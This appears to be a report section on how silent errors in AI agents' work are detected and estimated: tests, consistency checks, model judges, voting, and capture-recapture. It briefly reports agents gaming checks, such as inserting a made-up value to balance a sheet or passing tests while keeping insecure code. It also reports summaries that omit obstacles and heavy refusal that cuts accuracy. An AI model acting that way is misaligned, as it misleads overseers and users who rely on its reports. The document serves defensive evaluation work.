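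A test can also run the right code without checking the property that matters. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave seven agent systems 150 tasks that required making insecure code secure. Of 1,030 usable results, 170 (17%) passed the functional tests but had a confirmed security weakness. In one task, the code built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could have run their own commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the input's length but kept the dangerous call. Its code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

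Bai and colleagues found these cases with a security scanner and a score for how easily an attacker could exploit the code. Together they flagged 252 results that had passed the functional tests. A manual review confirmed 170 of them, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. The 17% does not estimate how common such failures are, because the researchers did not choose the tasks at random, all seven systems used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and the review covered only flagged code.

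Tests also miss many ordinary faults in model-written code. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites found at most about 30% of the faults, even when they included inputs that triggered the faults and the test writer had a description of the intended behavior. An input that triggers a fault can't reveal it if the test expects the wrong result, which is the oracle problem Panko described for spreadsheets.

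Tests are much better at catching errors that people already know about. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) used 29 real bugs in Python projects. General tests that people had written earlier caught five (17%), while tests that a model wrote after seeing a description of each bug and its fix caught 20 (69%). This fits Panko's advice to use trial inputs mainly for checking a spreadsheet after a change.

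### Consistency rules

Even when nobody knows the right answer, a check can compare numbers that have to agree. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this approach on data services that agents query.

Researchers first sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research services, such as databases of proteins, species and scientific papers. Eleven failed silently in at least one way, returning a response that looked normal. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole database, which was up to 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter if its value contained a typo.

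Their main rule works as follows. Suppose an agent asks how many samples in a catalog are human and come from the liver. The harness then asks for two more counts, the human samples that do not come from the liver and all the human samples. If the service works properly,

$$N(\text{human, liver}) + N(\text{human, not liver}) = N(\text{human})$$

For example, if the counts for two tissues are 30 and 90, the count for both together should be 120. A service that ignores the tissue returns 120 for all three queries, and the check fails because 120 + 120 is not 120. The failure shows that the service did not answer the question, but it does not reveal the right count.

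In the main experiment, seven open-weight models answered counting questions about a catalog of 400 records. The researchers planted faults that recurred on every call, so asking again did not help. They compared the rule with a model judge, which also received the extra counts in some versions.

| Check | What followed a flag | Wrong answers in runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.0% |
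| Judge without the extra counts | Advice to the agent | 71.7% |
| Judge without the extra counts | The harness withheld the count | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra counts | Advice to the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge with the extra counts | The harness withheld the count | 6.1% |
| Rule | Warning to the agent | 70.1% |
| Rule | Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Rule | The harness withheld the count | 1.7% |

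The judge needed the extra counts because a single wrong count gives no sign that it is wrong. With them, the judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. But in 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent reported the flagged count despite the judge's advice.

Agents gave wrong answers even when they had noticed the problem. After a warning from the rule, their stated confidence fell to 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The State Checker instruction in RITE similarly made agents more suspicious but improved their answers only modestly. Allowing agents to give no answer helped a great deal on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

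The results were much more consistent when the harness made the decision. It repeated a failed call once, withheld the count if the rule failed again, and accepted only counts that had passed. No model then gave a wrong answer in more than 4% of runs with a fault, and accuracy in runs without a fault stayed at 84.9%. However, the share of correct answers in runs with a fault also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Nearly all the other runs with a fault ended with the answer that the count could not be determined. The harness turned silent errors into explicit failures, which is usually better for the user but still leaves them without a count.

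Stronger models need this protection too. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89% of runs with a fault, more than the average open-weight model. A warning reduced this to 11%, and enforcement to zero. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a warning did not help (63% wrong with it, 59% without). Three GPT-5.6 models rarely gave a wrong count when told to run the check themselves, but their accuracy in runs without a fault fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

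The rule misses any fault that keeps the counts consistent. If a service wrongly counts some samples as liver samples and omits them from its counts for other tissues, the numbers still add up. Dip and colleagues tried six new types of fault after finalizing the method, and the share of wrong answers fell only from 61% to 25%. They also tested a version in which the harness recalculated the count by another route. On the new faults, this version recovered more correct counts but labeled 49 wrong ones as verified.

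False alarms make up a larger share of flags when faults are rarer. If one run in 20 had a fault, about three quarters of the judge's flags would be false alarms. The rule itself should raise fewer false alarms, because the numbers it compares must agree if the service works properly. It can still raise one if, for example, the database changes between queries.

A simpler check prevented most wrong counts in a test on nine real services. The researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name, and without a check the agents reported a wrong count 90% of the time. When the harness rejected any request with a parameter missing from the service's published list, wrong counts fell to 21% and correct counts rose from 4% to 71%. The rejection was an explicit failure, which signaled to the agents that they had to try a different request.

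Consistency rules, like rebuilding a spreadsheet, obtain the same quantity in two ways and look for a difference. Rebuilding exposed the errors in Lukasic's two models. Consistency rules also resemble the check that a balance sheet balances, which agents in FrontierFinance defeated by inserting a made-up value. It is harder for an agent to defeat a consistency rule this way when the harness sends the extra queries and decides what to do with the result.

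### Models as inspectors

Many errors do not break any rule that anyone could write in advance. A model can inspect the work instead, but it usually has no correct answer to compare the work with.

*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested 20 models on a simple profit-and-loss sheet with 12 planted errors, as part of the FLARE benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while GPT-4o mini found two. The median was nine, or 75%. People averaged 60%, but on different spreadsheets.

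The stronger models generally found the errors in logic, which people often miss. But many models overlooked a unit price of 50 instead of 500, or the misspelling "Decemeber". A misspelled heading does not change any result, so the score does not measure only silent errors. Thorne does not report false alarms.

A second sheet was much harder. It contained four errors in formulas that classify triangles by side length. No model pointed out more than one error, and none noticed that two formulas returned the wrong side. Both results are from 2025 and are a poor guide to current models.

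*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes 100 debugging tasks in much larger workbooks, which average 21 worksheets. Experts planted the errors, and the models were not told what or where they were. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, corrected 50% of the cells that needed changing but completely repaired only 12% of the workbooks. An automated analysis of its failures found that it had most often inspected too little of the workbook or changed the wrong cells.

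Correcting an error is harder than finding it, so these figures probably understate how many errors the models found. In tasks about wrong plus or minus signs, Opus corrected 87% of the cells. In tasks about error values such as #REF!, it corrected only 18%, even though the workbook displays those errors.

AI reviewers of scientific papers also vary widely in how many errors they find. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best system found 71 and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and varied how obvious they were. Three of the stronger systems found 57% to 73% of the most subtle errors, while two specialized open-weight systems found fewer than 3% of all the errors.

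Results for natural errors are even more varied:

- For *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a person and a model judge independently examined 224 runs of industrial workflows for hallucinations, meaning unfounded statements. The judge flagged 92% of the runs in which the person had found one. About 20% of its flags were false alarms by the person's standard.
- In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the defects.
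- *PROBE* (2026) had ten models search entire software projects for bugs. The best result was 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. Most of the models' other findings were also real bugs, according to a panel of model judges. They more often involved a local mistake such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned inputs that the code did not handle properly.

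Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. MBABench-2.0's judge, for example, missed a larger share of the violations in real attempts than of planted violations. The 92% figure does not fit this pattern, but it was measured against one person's judgment, and people miss errors too. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since searching an entire software project is much harder than reading one run.

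A judge can also have a high detection rate because it flags almost everything. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault did not affect the final reply, and the judge saw only the customer's request and that reply, so it could not have detected these faults. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs that contained them, and the same share of the original, correct runs.

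Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct runs that the judge flags:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{fault}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no fault})$$

The judge's apparent detection rate shrinks from 84% to 39 percentage points for faults that spoiled the task's outcome, and from 45% to five points for faults that did not. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, the judge that saw the extra counts scores about 69 points.

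*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it evaluates, so they do not generally carry over from one agent to another. A company therefore cannot safely rely on a detection rate from someone else's study and would have to measure the judge on its own agent's work.

Having one agent review another's work does not solve the problem either. Most of the multi-agent systems that Bai and colleagues tested included a reviewer, but in the confirmed cases it rarely flagged the weakness. In one case, the planning agent omitted a restriction on which files a user could open, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code after checking that it was functionally complete. A reviewer that compares the code only with the plan will miss whatever the plan left out.

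### Combining several models

Several inspectors can find many more errors than one. The AI reviewers in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone found 71. This closely resembles team inspection of spreadsheets, where the improvement also came from merging the inspectors' lists. But merging also combines the false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

Voting is different because it selects the most common answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a model working alone would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000.

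The researchers made each move a separate task for a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which received the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They ran the model repeatedly on each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed every move correctly.

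If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that the right answer gets $k$ votes ahead first is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

| Chance that one answer is right | One vote ahead | Three votes ahead | Ten votes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 2% |

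Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, as in the last row, more votes make the error more certain. This can happen even when the average error rate is low. For example, voting removes almost all errors if a model has a 1% chance of error at every step, but none if it always makes the same mistake at 1% of the steps. The average error rate is 1% in both cases.

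The errors in the Hanoi experiment were mostly of the first kind. Before the full run, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. But errors sometimes coincided in the full run, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The task also suited the method unusually well, since the model had the strategy and each move was small and easy to compare.

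Office work is more likely to produce shared mistakes, such as the wrong figure for share capital that seven agents gave in MBABench-2.0. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand it the same way the next time.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to a multiple-choice test with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The problem may therefore grow as models improve.

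Shared mistakes also affect model judges. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own, and it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. As a result, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a vote cannot identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

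Merging lists of suspected errors works better than voting on answers. If only one of three inspectors notices that a total leaves out a row, the others can open the formula and confirm it. If three models vote on the total instead, the two that missed the row outvote the one that included it.

Different agent systems can also share mistakes. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 107 of the 170 security failures came from 26 tasks on which at least three of the seven systems left the same weakness. All seven used the same model and similar instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Either way, running the task on another system with the same model would often have repeated the error.

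### The agent's own report

An agent usually ends with a summary of what it did, which is the only check many users make, but the summary can omit what they need to know. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. When the summary omits such an obstacle, a failure that was explicit to the agent becomes silent for the user. Additional instructions in OpenAI's Codex harness substantially reduced these omissions.

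Automatic status reports can be wrong. In the personal-assistant system, a script that prepared a weekly review recorded a success whether or not its call to the model succeeded. When the call failed, the script filled the review with leftover headings. This continued for weeks because the result looked plausible at a glance.

It is safer for the harness to compare the agent's report with the outcome, for example by looking up a reservation the agent reports making. Dip and colleagues list reading back what an agent has written as a possible check, but have not tested it.

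## Estimating the errors that remain in a workflow

An agent that introduces a silent error in 2% of its steps will leave at least one error in about 64% of its 50-step runs if nobody checks the work. A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors lowers that to 33%. Both figures come from a formula with four inputs, and spreadsheet research can supply rough starting values for some of them. But a company can only learn how much of its agents' work is wrong by measuring it.

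### The formula

Let $p$ be the step error rate, $d$ the detection rate and $m$ the impact share. A step spoils the result if the agent introduces an error, the review misses it, and the error changes something that someone uses. The chance of all three is $p(1-d)m$. Over $n$ steps, the chance of a wrong result is

$$P(\text{wrong result}) = 1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)m\bigr)^n$$

This is the same compounding formula as for workbooks, but with a smaller error rate per step. Setting $d=0$ and $m=1$ gives the share of runs that contain any error.

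In a run of 50 steps with $p$ = 2%, the chance of at least one error without review is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 63.6%. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors leaves 0.8% of steps with an error, so the chance falls to $1-0.992^{50}$, or 33.1%. A team that finds 80% leaves 0.4% of steps with an error, and the chance falls to 18.2%. If 60% of the errors the team misses matter, 11.3% of runs have at least one that does.

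| | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error, no review | 39.5% | 63.6% | 92.3% |
| Any error, after a reviewer who finds 60% | 18.2% | 33.1% | 63.6% |
| Any error, after a team that finds 80% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| An error that matters, after the same team | 5.8% | 11.3% | 26.0% |

Some percentages appear more than once because they depend only on the product $p(1-d)m$. For example, an agent with a 5% error rate and a reviewer who finds 60% of errors gives the same percentage as an agent with a 2% error rate and no reviewer.

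When errors are common, review removes many of them but makes few runs error-free. At $p$ = 5%, a run has 2.5 errors on average, and the reviewer reduces that to one. The share of runs with at least one error falls by less than a third, because many runs had several errors and still have one or more after review.

### What the formula assumes

- Every step has the same chance of introducing an error, whatever happened in earlier steps, and introduces at most one.
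- The agent does not repair its errors later in the run.
- The reviewer has the same chance of finding each error, however many others there are.
- Whoever finds an error corrects it and does not add a new one.
- Every error that the review misses has the same chance of mattering, and errors don't cancel out.

Agents sometimes recover from silent errors. In the RITE experiments by Zhang and colleagues, about a third of runs with a planted silent error still succeeded. An estimate can account for recovery either by counting only the errors still present when the run ends or by counting every error and using a lower $m$. Doing both would count the same recoveries twice.

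The detection rate can also change with the number of errors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security weaknesses in files that contain one, three, five or nine of them. In C programs, Llama 3.3 found 94% of the weaknesses when there was one per file, but 46% when there were nine. It missed about 0.06 weaknesses per file in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and the detection rate may fall less with newer ones. But a rate measured on runs with a single planted error could be much too high for the runs with the most errors.

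The share of runs that still contain an error after review also depends on how a company distributes its checking. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in every run, 33.1% of runs still contain an error. That falls to 25.4% if the company instead checks 60% of runs perfectly and skips the rest, even though the average detection rate is the same.

Assuming that all runs are equally risky distorts the unreviewed figures more than any other assumption. Suppose half the runs have a step error rate of 0.5% and the other half 3.5%, so the average is still 2%. An error then occurs in 22.2% of the lower-rate runs and 83.2% of the higher-rate runs, or 52.7% overall, compared with 63.6% when every run has the 2% rate. The higher-rate runs contain seven eighths of the errors. After a reviewer has found 60% of the errors, the gap between the two estimates shrinks from 10.9 percentage points to 3.0 (30.1%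 of runs with mixed rates, 33.1% with equal rates), because fewer runs then have more than one error.

The same mixture can mislead someone who tracks the error rate from step to step. Of the runs that reach step 50 without an error, 82% belong to the good half. Across all the runs that get this far, the average risk of an error at the next step is about 1%, half the starting average, although no individual run has become safer. Zhao notes that Ord had already mentioned this effect in a 2025 footnote.

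One error may also make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for a coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably account for some of this gap, since they produce more failed edits. The paper treats the compounding formula only as a baseline, because dependence between steps can make the true success rate much higher or lower.

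*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, the drop was larger than the formula predicted. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because if one uncorrected error is enough to spoil a run, further errors can't lower the success rate. Longer tasks may simply be harder at every step. One model failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, which fits this explanation at least as well as the paper's. Success was also about the same on long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), which a constant error rate wouldn't produce.

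### Which spreadsheet figures carry over

An agent's step is comparable to a unique formula in a spreadsheet rather than a copied cell, because the step and the formula each represent roughly one decision. The comparison is loose because steps vary so much in size.

$p$ and $n$ have to use the same unit. The Dartmouth auditors recorded 0.18 error instances per 100 formula cells. Applying that per-cell rate to 150 unique formulas would predict errors in 24% of workbooks, but the auditors found errors in 94%.

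The range of 1% to 5% comes from humans, and benchmark results can't easily replace it with a rate for agents. In MBABench-2.0, the most accurate agent got at least one answer wrong in 41% of the harder tasks. About 1.1% of steps would have introduced an error that spoiled the result if each task took 50 steps, or about 0.3% if each took 200.

The detection rates are better starting values, because people still do much of the reviewing. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) cites a literature review in which software inspections found 57% of defects on average, close to the 60% for spreadsheets. But in the experiment with a coding agent, people found and fixed only 39% of the silent errors. Lowering $d$ from 0.6 to 0.39 raises the share of 50-step runs with an error after review from 33.1% to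 45.9%.

The impact share is even less certain. It was 60% in the 25 workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited and 87% in RITE. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a model to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes (33%) more substantive. In the example with a team of reviewers, raising the impact share from 33% to 87% raises the share of runs with an error that matters from 6% to 16%.

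The analogy is still useful without these numbers. Long chains of decisions are fragile whether people or agents make them, and better agents will probably be given longer tasks. If errors are independent, an agent that makes an error in only one step in 1,000 will still make at least one in 39% of 500-step runs. Spreadsheet research also showed how the formula could fail. The Dartmouth audit found more clean workbooks than independent errors would produce, and Laban and colleagues later found more runs without a critical failure than the formula predicts. When an agent produces a workbook, people can inspect it with the same methods they use for any other workbook.

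One argument against the analogy is that Panko explains human error rates by the limits of human attention and memory, and there is no reason why a language model should share those limits. Another is that human error rates have looked much the same since the 1980s, while models change much faster, as the benchmark by Laban and colleagues showed. An error rate measured for one model may therefore be badly out of date for the next.

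The formula also does not capture whether runs share the same errors. Twenty-five developers make their mistakes separately, but a company may use the same model for 1,000 runs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model misreads a certain instruction. If this happens independently in each run, about ten runs will be wrong. If the model either always misreads the instruction or never does, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 runs will be wrong. The expected number of wrong runs is the same, but the second case is much more dangerous, and an estimate for a single run cannot distinguish the two.

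These objections are good reasons not to borrow the error rates, but the arithmetic for a single run still applies if someone measures its inputs on the agent's own work.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to measure the remaining errors is to choose runs at random and check every step against the original request and data. They have to be chosen at random because runs that users complained about will be worse than average. This audit gives the share of wrong runs without the formula, but the formula is still useful for predicting how that share would change if the runs became longer or the review improved.

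Suppose auditors check 100 runs of 50 steps each and find 60 errors, or 1.2% of steps. If they find 60% of the errors, the true rate is 1.2% divided by 0.6, or 2%. Making this correction matters at least as much as taking a large sample.

If 33 of the 100 runs contain an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all runs with an error is roughly 24% to 42%. Errors cluster within runs, so the 5,000 steps give a less precise estimate than 5,000 independent observations would. Finding no errors in 50 runs is compatible with an error in almost 6% of all runs, even if the auditors never miss one.

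Auditors can measure $m$ as Powell and colleagues did, by correcting each error separately and recording whether an important result changes. They should also ask the person who requested the work whether each issue is really an error, since most of the issues raised in that study turned out not to be.

A model judge can check far more runs than people can, but its count needs correcting for both missed errors and false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring both on a sample that people have labeled. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the runs with an error, a share $f$ of the runs without one and a share $F$ of all runs, then

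$$\text{share of runs with an error} = \frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

The denominator is the difference that Mohammadi recommends reporting for a judge. The judge with extra counts in the study by Dip and colleagues flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of runs without one. If it flagged 20% of a company's runs, the corrected estimate would be 8.9%. If its false alarm rate on that company's work were 17% instead, the estimate would be 4.6%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false alarm rate can halve or double the estimate.

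### Planting errors to measure detection

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in a program before testing it. Suppose someone plants 20 errors and the testers find 12 of them, along with 30 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found 60% of those too, so the program had 50 natural errors, of which 20 remain.

*To Err Is Human* provides the figures needed to estimate how many mistakes a checker misses. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in papers, and their AI checker found 60% of them. In another 60 papers, chosen at random, the checker reported 316 possible mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives a total of about 438 mistakes, or 7.3 per paper, compared with the 4.4 per paper that were found and confirmed. With only 90 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could easily be between 50% and 70%, which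 would put the total between about 375 and 525.

The weak point is the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues report the software researcher John Musa's objection that planted errors are much easier to find. If he is right, the detection rate is too high and the estimate of remaining errors is too low. The result also depends heavily on which errors someone chooses to plant. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models quickly saturated the benchmark, and it took several attempts to make the errors harder.

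It helps to measure each type of error separately. Litvak suggests that if systems catch only 10% of a certain type, there are probably ten times as many as they report. Litvak acknowledges that this doesn't work for types that no system can catch, such as the seven omissions that every AI reviewer missed. A company could also plant errors from its agents' past runs in copies of correct work. Those errors would be realistic, but someone must have found them once, so the ones that are hardest to find would still be missing.

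### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who review the same work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 on both lists.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 8 | 4 |
| First reviewer missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The first reviewer found 12 errors and the second found 10. Eight errors were on both lists, so together they found 14. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the errors, the total is 15, which leaves about one that neither reviewer found.

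In general, if the reviewers find $a$ and $b$ errors, of which $c$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

According to Klazar's *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025), the mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975. Biologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many in the next catch are marked, which is why the method is called capture-recapture.

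The answer is uncertain when the numbers are this small. A common variant, Chapman's estimator, reduces the bias in small samples:

$$N \approx \frac{(a+1)(b+1)}{c+1}-1$$

This gives 14.9 errors in the example. The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which applied the method to two automated classifiers, gives a 95% interval of 12.6 to 17.2. The reviewers have already found 14 errors, so between zero and three could remain. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) prefers such intervals to a single number for this reason.

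When a run has only one or two errors, reviewers' findings can overlap very little, but reviewers can add up their counts across many runs. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs only these totals.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder for the other to find. Suppose the work in the example also contains five omissions that neither reviewer could have noticed. The lists still have 12 and 10 errors, with eight in common, and the estimate is still 15. But the true total is 20, so six errors remain unfound instead of one, and the reviewers cannot tell this from their lists.

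Even partial blind spots can make the estimate of remaining errors too low. In the earlier illustration of team inspection, each person had a 95% chance of finding an easy error and a 31% chance of finding a hard one. If there were 50 of each, two people would each find about 63 errors, and about 50 of those would be the same. Together they would find 76 errors, and the estimated total would be 79. They would conclude that three errors remained, when there were really 24.

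AI reviewers also tend to detect the same errors as one another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the correlation between the errors that pairs of systems detected ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical detections. For two reviewers who each find 60 of 100 errors, the effect would be as follows.

| Correlation | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
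|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 88 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.54 | 49 | 74 | 2 | 29 |

As reviewers become more alike, they miss more errors, but the estimate of how many they missed falls. Running one model twice would be the extreme case. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeat runs found no additional errors, so the error lists from two runs of one model would overlap almost completely, and the estimate of remaining errors would be close to zero.

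Two different models may also be too similar. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to name the same limitations of cancer research papers, while human experts generally named different ones. A person and a model are probably a better pair.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If each reviewer in the first example also reports three false errors, the estimate rises from 15 to 24, because the reviewers' false findings don't match. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares such findings to the "ghost" animals that ecologists create when they misidentify an animal they have already caught. The estimate is also too high when reviewers specialize in different types of error, because they find few of the same ones. An overestimate may waste some time on another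 review, which is less harmful than letting errors through because the estimate was too low.

### How well the method has worked

Researchers at Bell Labs first applied capture-recapture to software inspections in the early 1990s. They did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, which is a weak test. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) that the method underestimates the number of defects because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

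Briand and colleagues provided a better test in 1997. Software professionals at NASA had inspected documents that specified what a program should do and contained naturally occurring defects, such as a 17-page cash machine specification with 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible group of two to six inspectors, used six methods to estimate the total number of defects, and compared the estimates with the known number. The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no method was accurate enough to use, and the best one for three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the best methods were typically off by 5% to 16%.

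The method they recommended, the jackknife, allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it looks at how many errors only one of the $k$ reviewers found:

$$N \approx \text{errors found} + \frac{k-1}{k} \times \text{errors found by only one reviewer}$$

If many errors are on only one reviewer's list, the reviewers have probably missed others. With the 50 easy and 50 hard errors from the example above, four reviewers would find about 89, of which 20 would be on only one list. The estimated total is 104, much closer to the true 100 than the estimate of 79 from two reviewers. The estimate still excludes errors that nobody is able to find.

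*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most later evaluations also favored the jackknife, but that few reported experience from real projects. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) extended the method to software testing by large groups of outside testers.

Asking reviewers how many of the errors they think they found takes less work. El Emam and colleagues tried this with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom who had inspected code using a checklist. The median error of the engineers' estimates was zero, which is surprising given how overconfident spreadsheet developers are. But a median of zero means only that guesses were as likely to be too high as too low, so one engineer's guess could still be far off.

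There are a few applications to AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions one that estimated how complete a model's security audits were and another that used model judges to count wrongly labeled data. In the second, the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Theodoro's own experiments estimated how many of an agent's actions were missing from every log, not how many errors there were. They still clearly test for shared blind spots because the true number was known. Software replayed recorded agent sessions while the programs that forwarded two of the logs were stopped and restarted. The third record was the final state of the system, such as which database entries had changed. The 95% interval based on all three records contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs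 because of technical faults.

Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The same outages had removed records from both logs, so comparing the logs revealed little about the records missing from both. For an agent's errors, the equivalent of the third record would be a check that works differently from reading the steps. One reviewer could read the run, and another could rebuild the result from the original request without seeing the agent's work.
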